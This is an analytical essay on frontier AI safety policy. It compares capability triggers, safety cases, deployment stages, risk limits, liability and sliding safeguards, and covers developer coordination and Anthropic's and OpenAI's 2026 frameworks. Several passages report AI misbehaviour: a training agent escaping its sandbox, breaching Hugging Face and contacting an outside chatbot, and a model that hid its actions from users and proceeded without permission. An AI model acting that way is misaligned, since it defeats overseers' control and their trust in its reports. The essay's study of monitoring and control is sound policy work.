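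Barrett and Dannenberg credit the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, to its trade restrictions, which made it costly for a country to stay out. By contrast, they say, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases gave the United States no reason to join and Canada no reason to comply. Both treaties set fixed numerical limits, so the limits can't explain why only one worked.

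### What AI triggers have coordinated so far

AI developers quickly converged on the general form of if-then commitments. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies later built classifiers like Anthropic's against weapons requests. GovAI counts eleven other companies with such frameworks. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says up to twenty companies have signed the international promise to write one. He calls the policies a "pseudo-standard" that lets people directly compare the safety plans of very different firms.

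However, the companies share a format but have not agreed on common triggers. Each defines its own levels in its own words and reserves the right to change them.

Anthropic had planned to apply safeguards on its own when a model reached an important trigger, and then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. It expected to need those companies and governments at the higher triggers. A report by the think tank RAND says that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

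In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that using its triggers to build consensus about the risks "did not play out in practice", apart from a small effect. Because it was unsure whether its models had passed a trigger, it had only a weak case for asking others to act. A focal point works because everyone can see when they have reached it, and outsiders could hardly see that a trigger had been reached when the company itself was unsure.

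Anthropic blames not only ambiguity but also a political climate that had turned towards competition and economic growth, so even a clear crossing might have changed little. It wrote this before OpenAI found, on much firmer evidence, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's verdict therefore applies to ambiguous crossings and is weaker evidence of what would follow a clear one.

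The rewrite that month also changed how Anthropic responds to its rivals. Under the old policy, as GovAI explains, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if a competitor reached a trigger without equivalent protection. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Two developers that match each other will keep strong safeguards if they start with them, but if they start with weak ones, each will wait for the other to add more. The program that won Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, around 1980, cooperated on its first move and then copied its opponent's last move.

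Under the new policy, Anthropic does more than wait. It is keeping its existing safeguards, and it promises a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective ones if the cost is comparable. If several companies made that promise, one company's improvement could spread to the rest. But GovAI also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and a matching strategy can spread weaker commitments too.

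Costs also differ between companies. Painter reports that some firms reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person told him meeting the security requirements might mean moving the entire team onto that work. A shared trigger that Google can afford could nearly shut down a firm of that size. Since the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, he has also heard more developers ask what they owe the public if others have already passed a trigger without safeguards. If an attacker can use a model without safeguards, a developer that holds back loses business and adds very little safety.

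### Whether the developers want to cooperate at all

All of this assumes that each developer would like the others to slow down or spend more on safety, and would accept the same burden in return. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks this assumption is wrong. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks, or accept them in return for a chance of winning, and that these people would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left AI development. He compares competing with such rivals to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, which isn't defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

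To put his point into the game without a step, suppose the second developer thinks each set of safeguards is worth 1 to it, not 3. If both developers adopt safeguards, it gets 2 and spends 4, so it would refuse even a deal that both sides were certain to keep. For this developer, v is below K/N. Neither repeated play nor a well-chosen trigger will change its mind, because it sees nothing to gain from cooperation.

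Karnofsky's view can be reconciled with Anthropic's official reasoning, though the two seem to conflict. GovAI reports that the company's main justification for the rewrite was a collective action problem. One company can't keep the risk low alone, because the risk depends on what every developer does, but that doesn't mean the others secretly want a deal. Karnofsky's view is also convenient for him, since, as 80,000 Hours makes clear, he works for a leading developer and is married to its co-founder and president. That doesn't make it false, but he offers little evidence, beyond his own impressions, about what particular rivals want.

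Developers don't all have to agree, either. Suppose there are eight developers, and each one's safeguards cost it 4 and are worth 1 to every developer. Any five that cooperate will gain, even if the other three adopt no safeguards. Partial cooperation like this works for dangers that add up across models, but it fails when an attacker can pick the weakest model, which is where Karnofsky's tigers do the most harm.

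If-then commitments were also supposed to win over sceptics. A comment on the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* quotes Karnofsky's earlier hope for "a much broader consensus around conditional pausing" than around pausing immediately. Sceptics can easily agree to a conditional promise because they expect the condition never to be met. But the promise has to hold when developers who believe in the danger say that the condition has been met, and sceptics will then demand better evidence than the tests have so far provided. The plan therefore needed it to be clear when a threshold had been crossed, both so that willing developers would know when to pause and so that everyone else would be persuaded that there was a reason to pause.

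Oliver Habryka draws a different lesson from the same failure. In an exchange of comments with Karnofsky, he argued that safety advocates should have put their effort into explaining the danger of extinction to lawmakers and into direct regulation that takes effect at once, such as making developers liable for the harm their models cause or halting the construction of data centres. He thinks if-then commitments could have succeeded as public policy only if capability tests were written into law, and he has seen no credible proposal for doing that. He also thinks the commitments took up a large share of the field's talent, though he lowered his estimate of that share when Karnofsky challenged it.

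Karnofsky replied that attempts to slow AI down have made little progress, while the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has changed how companies behave. He also sees elements of this practice in California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Habryka rates the progress of direct regulation as "not great, but also not terrible". One of his main examples is SB 1047, a California bill with strong liability rules, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

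Karnofsky is more convincing about the legislation passed so far. But SB 53 lets developers choose the triggers in the frameworks they must publish and follow, so it does not set a common line for rivals, and Habryka is right that the original plan needed one. The two also disagree less than their argument suggests, since Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to get the risk really low unless everyone has to comply with the same rules.

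A law can succeed where a focal point can't because it changes the payoffs. In the game without a step, if a developer values each set of safeguards at 3, any fine over 1 for not paying for safeguards makes paying the better choice. If it values each set at only 1, the fine must be more than 3. Neither developer has to trust the other or care much about the future. But the fine works only if the regulator can tell who owes it.

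### Lines that outsiders can check

This helps explain why lawmakers who want a number have mostly chosen training compute. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 US executive order. Habryka says compute thresholds are the only ones that ever had much chance of becoming a basis for policy. Karnofsky replies that he has seen governments use them to decide who must report, but has seen almost no interest in using them to limit the size of training runs.

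The number is an arbitrary measure of danger, and Hooker's criticism of it on those grounds is hard to answer. It is still useful as a focal point, because a power of ten is easy to remember and to copy from one law to the next. More importantly, outsiders can check a developer's figure, so a breach is fairly likely to be noticed. In the table on repeated play, that could allow a deal to hold when the parties care only moderately about next year, instead of requiring them to care about it almost as much as this year. A capability trigger may describe the danger far better but still be worse at supporting a deal between companies that distrust each other.

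Distrustful states have made the same choice before. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, they counted launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes. The threat came from the warheads, but satellites could show the silos, not the number of warheads inside each missile. The limit on launchers held, and both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile.

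Developers can respond to compute thresholds in a similar way, by improving a model with methods that add little to its measured compute. Regulators can limit the damage by using the compute threshold as a filter to determine which developers must test their models, report the results and admit outside inspectors. Those inspectors could then tell rival developers whether a company's models have reached the capability triggers, so rivals wouldn't have to rely on the company's own measurements.

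## Policies that do without capability tiers

Inspectors can help rivals trust one another's test results, but someone still has to decide whether each model is above or below a trigger. A policy can avoid that decision if it is based on something other than capability, such as the strength of the safety argument, where the developer is using the model, or how much risk remains. Most of these policies still contain a step, but at a different point.

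### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the best-known attempt to loosen the tiers. According to GovAI, the old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond the company's current models. Anthropic dropped this approach partly because specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and partly because of ambiguous tests, internal pressure and the behaviour of rivals.

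Anthropic's policy still has a table of capability thresholds, but the company now recommends that a developer whose model reaches one make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control. The developer chooses the controls. Such an argument addresses safety more directly than a list of required controls, since a company could install every control on the list and still be unsafe, but it is harder to check. Anthropic warns that one company's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would like outside bodies to decide which developers must make such an argument and whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic has also suggested earlier, milder triggers for automated research, which would add steps.

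Anthropic also introduced two instruments that depend much less on triggers. One is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the risk that each threat still poses after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A Risk Report can therefore describe a danger that has grown within a tier, which a safety level could not. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

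The other instrument is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September.

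Unlike a trigger, a goal with a date does not adjust to the pace of progress. If risk doubles every year, a safeguard due in a year takes effect when risk is twice today's level. If progress is twice as fast, it takes effect at four times today's level, whereas a trigger set at twice today's level would have brought it into force six months earlier.

GovAI's reviewers disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to approve of much of it. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that the company won't follow. The Roadmap contains concrete near-term goals, whereas Anthropic had never clearly defined its higher safety levels. The Risk Reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. But the reviewers point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February version required an outside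 review only if a model had crossed the research trigger and the public report was heavily redacted. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to require one. The reviewers suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

They also doubt that a report can replace a pause. If Anthropic stopped work because a model was too dangerous, people would notice. They expect a much weaker reaction if it published a report calling the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

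### Safety cases

Anthropic's "strong argument" resembles a safety case, a structured argument that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used to show that a system is safe enough. Under a tiered policy, a developer shows which tier a model is in and then applies that tier's safeguards. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the model and its safeguards are safe together. In the formula for added attacks, the argument is about A, the final risk, not just p, the help the model gives.

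In 2024, Anthropic sketched what such arguments might look like for AI. It thought a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a step towards such a case. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

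A reader needs numbers to combine claims like these. If "very unlikely" misalignment could mean a 2 to 10 percent chance, and safeguards "somewhat likely" to work could mean 55 to 80 percent, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is between 0.4 and 4.5 percent. The highest figure is about eleven times the lowest, so two reviewers could accept the same wording with very different risks in mind. Anthropic also lists as a limit of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A safety case doesn't have to assume that danger grows smoothly or in jumps, but it has to address both possibilities.

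OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. As The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal use or public release.

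卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to suspend every run that relied on that case.

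The argument can be stronger or weaker, but the leaders must either let the run continue or stop it, so their decision must change at some level of strength. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system "does not pose unacceptable risk", which leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable. OpenAI also has to decide which runs count as "frontier". Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, propose that developers use safety cases to find out whether a system meets the thresholds in their frameworks, so they treat safety cases and thresholds as complementary.

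A broad safety review can catch a problem that a capability trigger would miss. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to an interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A developer looking only at capability would have had no reason to treat it more strictly than the model already on sale.

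Safety cases can also fail when the people writing them already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible precaution against this, though the dissenter works for the same company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", so reviewers have no settled standard to apply.

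### Safeguards for each stage

In its publication of 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and relies on different safeguards in each. During research it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident the model will behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees or customers can use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls such as classifiers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

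These steps are easier to justify than most capability triggers, because the danger probably jumps between stages. When a model moves to internal use, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The model can then do much more damage without having become more capable. OpenAI also knows exactly when the jump happens, because it decides when to give the model access.

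However, stages can't replace an assessment of capability. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was still at the research stage, and a weaker model at that stage would probably have stayed inside its sandbox. OpenAI therefore also checks whether the protections at each stage are sufficient for the particular model. In August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools for models of "Sol capability or higher", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Sol was an earlier OpenAI model, so this is a capability tier within a stage. The tier is at least fairly clear, since testers can compare a new model directly with one they already have.

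The same August rules told staff to pause any activity that looked like a serious security breach if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese account, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

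*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules for AI legislation. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposals. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, plans to try a 14-day wait. Outsiders could check a waiting period more easily than an argument, provided they could see when training ended and how the company then used the model. But lawmakers would still have to define which models count as more capable.

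### A limit on the risk itself

A developer could also state the greatest risk it will accept and apply whatever safeguards keep a model below that limit. This would address the complaint that nobody knows how much risk a capability trigger represents. Koessler and colleagues advise developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

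Developers have hardly begun to state their risk tolerance in numbers. In the 2025 evaluation, reviewers graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The reviewers found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical tolerance, and they gave one developer's framework a zero for this.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of its pumps and valves, which they know from long experience, but an AI developer has to combine guesses. Suppose a developer thinks that between 1 and 50 people would attempt an attack each year, that its model would add between 1 and 10 percentage points to each person's chance of success, and that its safeguards would miss between 1 and 10 percent of attempts. Suppose also that each range is 90 percent likely to contain the true value, and that the errors are independent and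 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The developer's 90 percent range for the number of attacks the model would add then runs from one every 1,800 years to one every 11 years.

Whether this developer meets a limit of one attack a century depends on which estimate it uses. Its middle estimate is one attack every 141 years, which is within the limit. Its average estimate is one every 43 years, more than twice the limit, because it gives weight to the small chance that the true rate is far worse. The average is the right figure for a limit on expected attacks, but a company that wanted to release the model could easily present the middle estimate as its best guess.

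A limit on the risk each developer adds also doesn't limit the total risk. If eight developers each add one attack a century, the public faces one every twelve and a half years. And the limit is a step, because a model just under it is acceptable and one just over it is not. But it does keep the remaining risk from climbing unnoticed, as long as the estimate is roughly right.

### Making developers pay for harm

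In principle, liability needs no trigger. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it would buy each safeguard as soon as the reduction in harm was worth the price. In the example with two packages of safeguards, it would adopt package A at a capability of 3 even if no rule required it to.

Liability avoids a step only if it is strict, meaning that the developer pays for harm however careful it was. A negligence rule brings the step back, because a developer that falls just short of reasonable care owes full damages, while one that just meets the standard owes nothing.

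Catastrophes cause a bigger problem, because no company can pay for them. Suppose the expected loss in the example comes from a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the developer could pay at most $20 billion. It would then bear only 2 percent of the loss, so it would be 5.6 years late in adopting package A. If the law required it to carry $200 billion of insurance, and its premium fell when its safeguards improved, it would still be 2.3 years late. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for a single accident at roughly $16 billion, and the government also licenses reactors.

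Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a partial remedy in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). When a developer's model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar disaster, the extra damages might be a billion dollars. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But a court would need to estimate that chance, and an insurer setting a premium would have the same difficulty. An insurer can also refuse to cover a model, which is another yes-or-no decision.

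Liability is more promising as a supplement to tiers. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's proposal, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they followed all the new safety rules. A developer whose model is just below a trigger would then still have a reason to take cheap precautions, which the trigger alone doesn't give it.

### More tiers, or a slope

The most direct answer to the objection about smooth risk is to make the steps smaller. Suppose risk doubles with each year of progress, and the developer strengthens its safeguards whenever the remaining risk climbs back to a fixed ceiling. By the last of these triggers, the safeguards have to stop 99 percent of the harm. The table shows the effect of spreading this reduction evenly over more triggers.

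| Number of triggers | Risk just below a trigger compared with just above it | Progress before the risk is back at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 3.2 times | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 1.6 times | 0.7 years |

The first few extra triggers help a lot, but measurement error in the tests soon limits the benefit of adding more. If a test has a standard error of half a year of progress, the 90 percent range for a model's risk spans about a factor of three. With four triggers, the steps are already about that size. With ten, the developer would often put a model in the wrong tier, and a test error might lead it to give a model weaker safeguards than its less capable predecessor.

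A sliding scheme, in which safeguards rise continuously with measured capability, is the extreme case of adding triggers. It and strict liability are the only schemes here that remove the steps, and it suits safeguards that a developer can adjust by degrees. It also weakens the incentive to distort results. A developer that slightly understated a model's capability would avoid only a small increase in safeguards, whereas near a trigger the same understatement could let it avoid a whole package of them. But developers could benefit from small distortions at every level of capability, and outsiders would find these harder to spot than a missing package. No leading developer has published a formula of this kind.

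### How the alternatives compare

| Policy | Remaining risk | What outsiders can check | Room for self-serving judgement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers | Rises within each tier | Test results, if they can run the tests | Whether a model has reached the trigger | A whole package of safeguards at once |
| Safety cases | Depends on what reviewers accept | The argument, if they can see the evidence | What counts as a strong argument | Expert time and slower releases |
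| Stages | Rises as models improve within a stage | Public release, but little of what comes before | When a model is ready to move on | Isolation and monitoring of every frontier model |
| Risk limit | Capped, if the estimate is right | The calculation, but hardly the inputs | Every input | Studies to narrow the estimates |
| Sliding safeguards | Fairly even, if the measure is good | The measurement | Many small distortions | Constant measurement and adjustment |
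| Liability | Depends on how much the developer can pay | Harm that has already happened | The developer's view of its own risk | Damages and premiums |

Tiers handle remaining risk poorly but are fairly easy to check. Most policies that track risk more closely require outsiders to trust the developer's own estimates, so they would work better with better measurements or stronger inspectors. Combining tiers with these policies makes more sense than choosing one. A trigger can determine when a developer must write a safety case, and the safety case can address differences between models above the trigger.

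Companies that had been loosening or rewriting their capability thresholds soon favoured them again. The Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that lawmakers block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Hours later, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". To pass the first one, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones, and it accepts that interpreting those standards will take some judgement.

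OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity changes smoothly and could support a sliding scale, but OpenAI wants to use it to set thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The figures OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Training compute also misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, but outsiders can at least check it.
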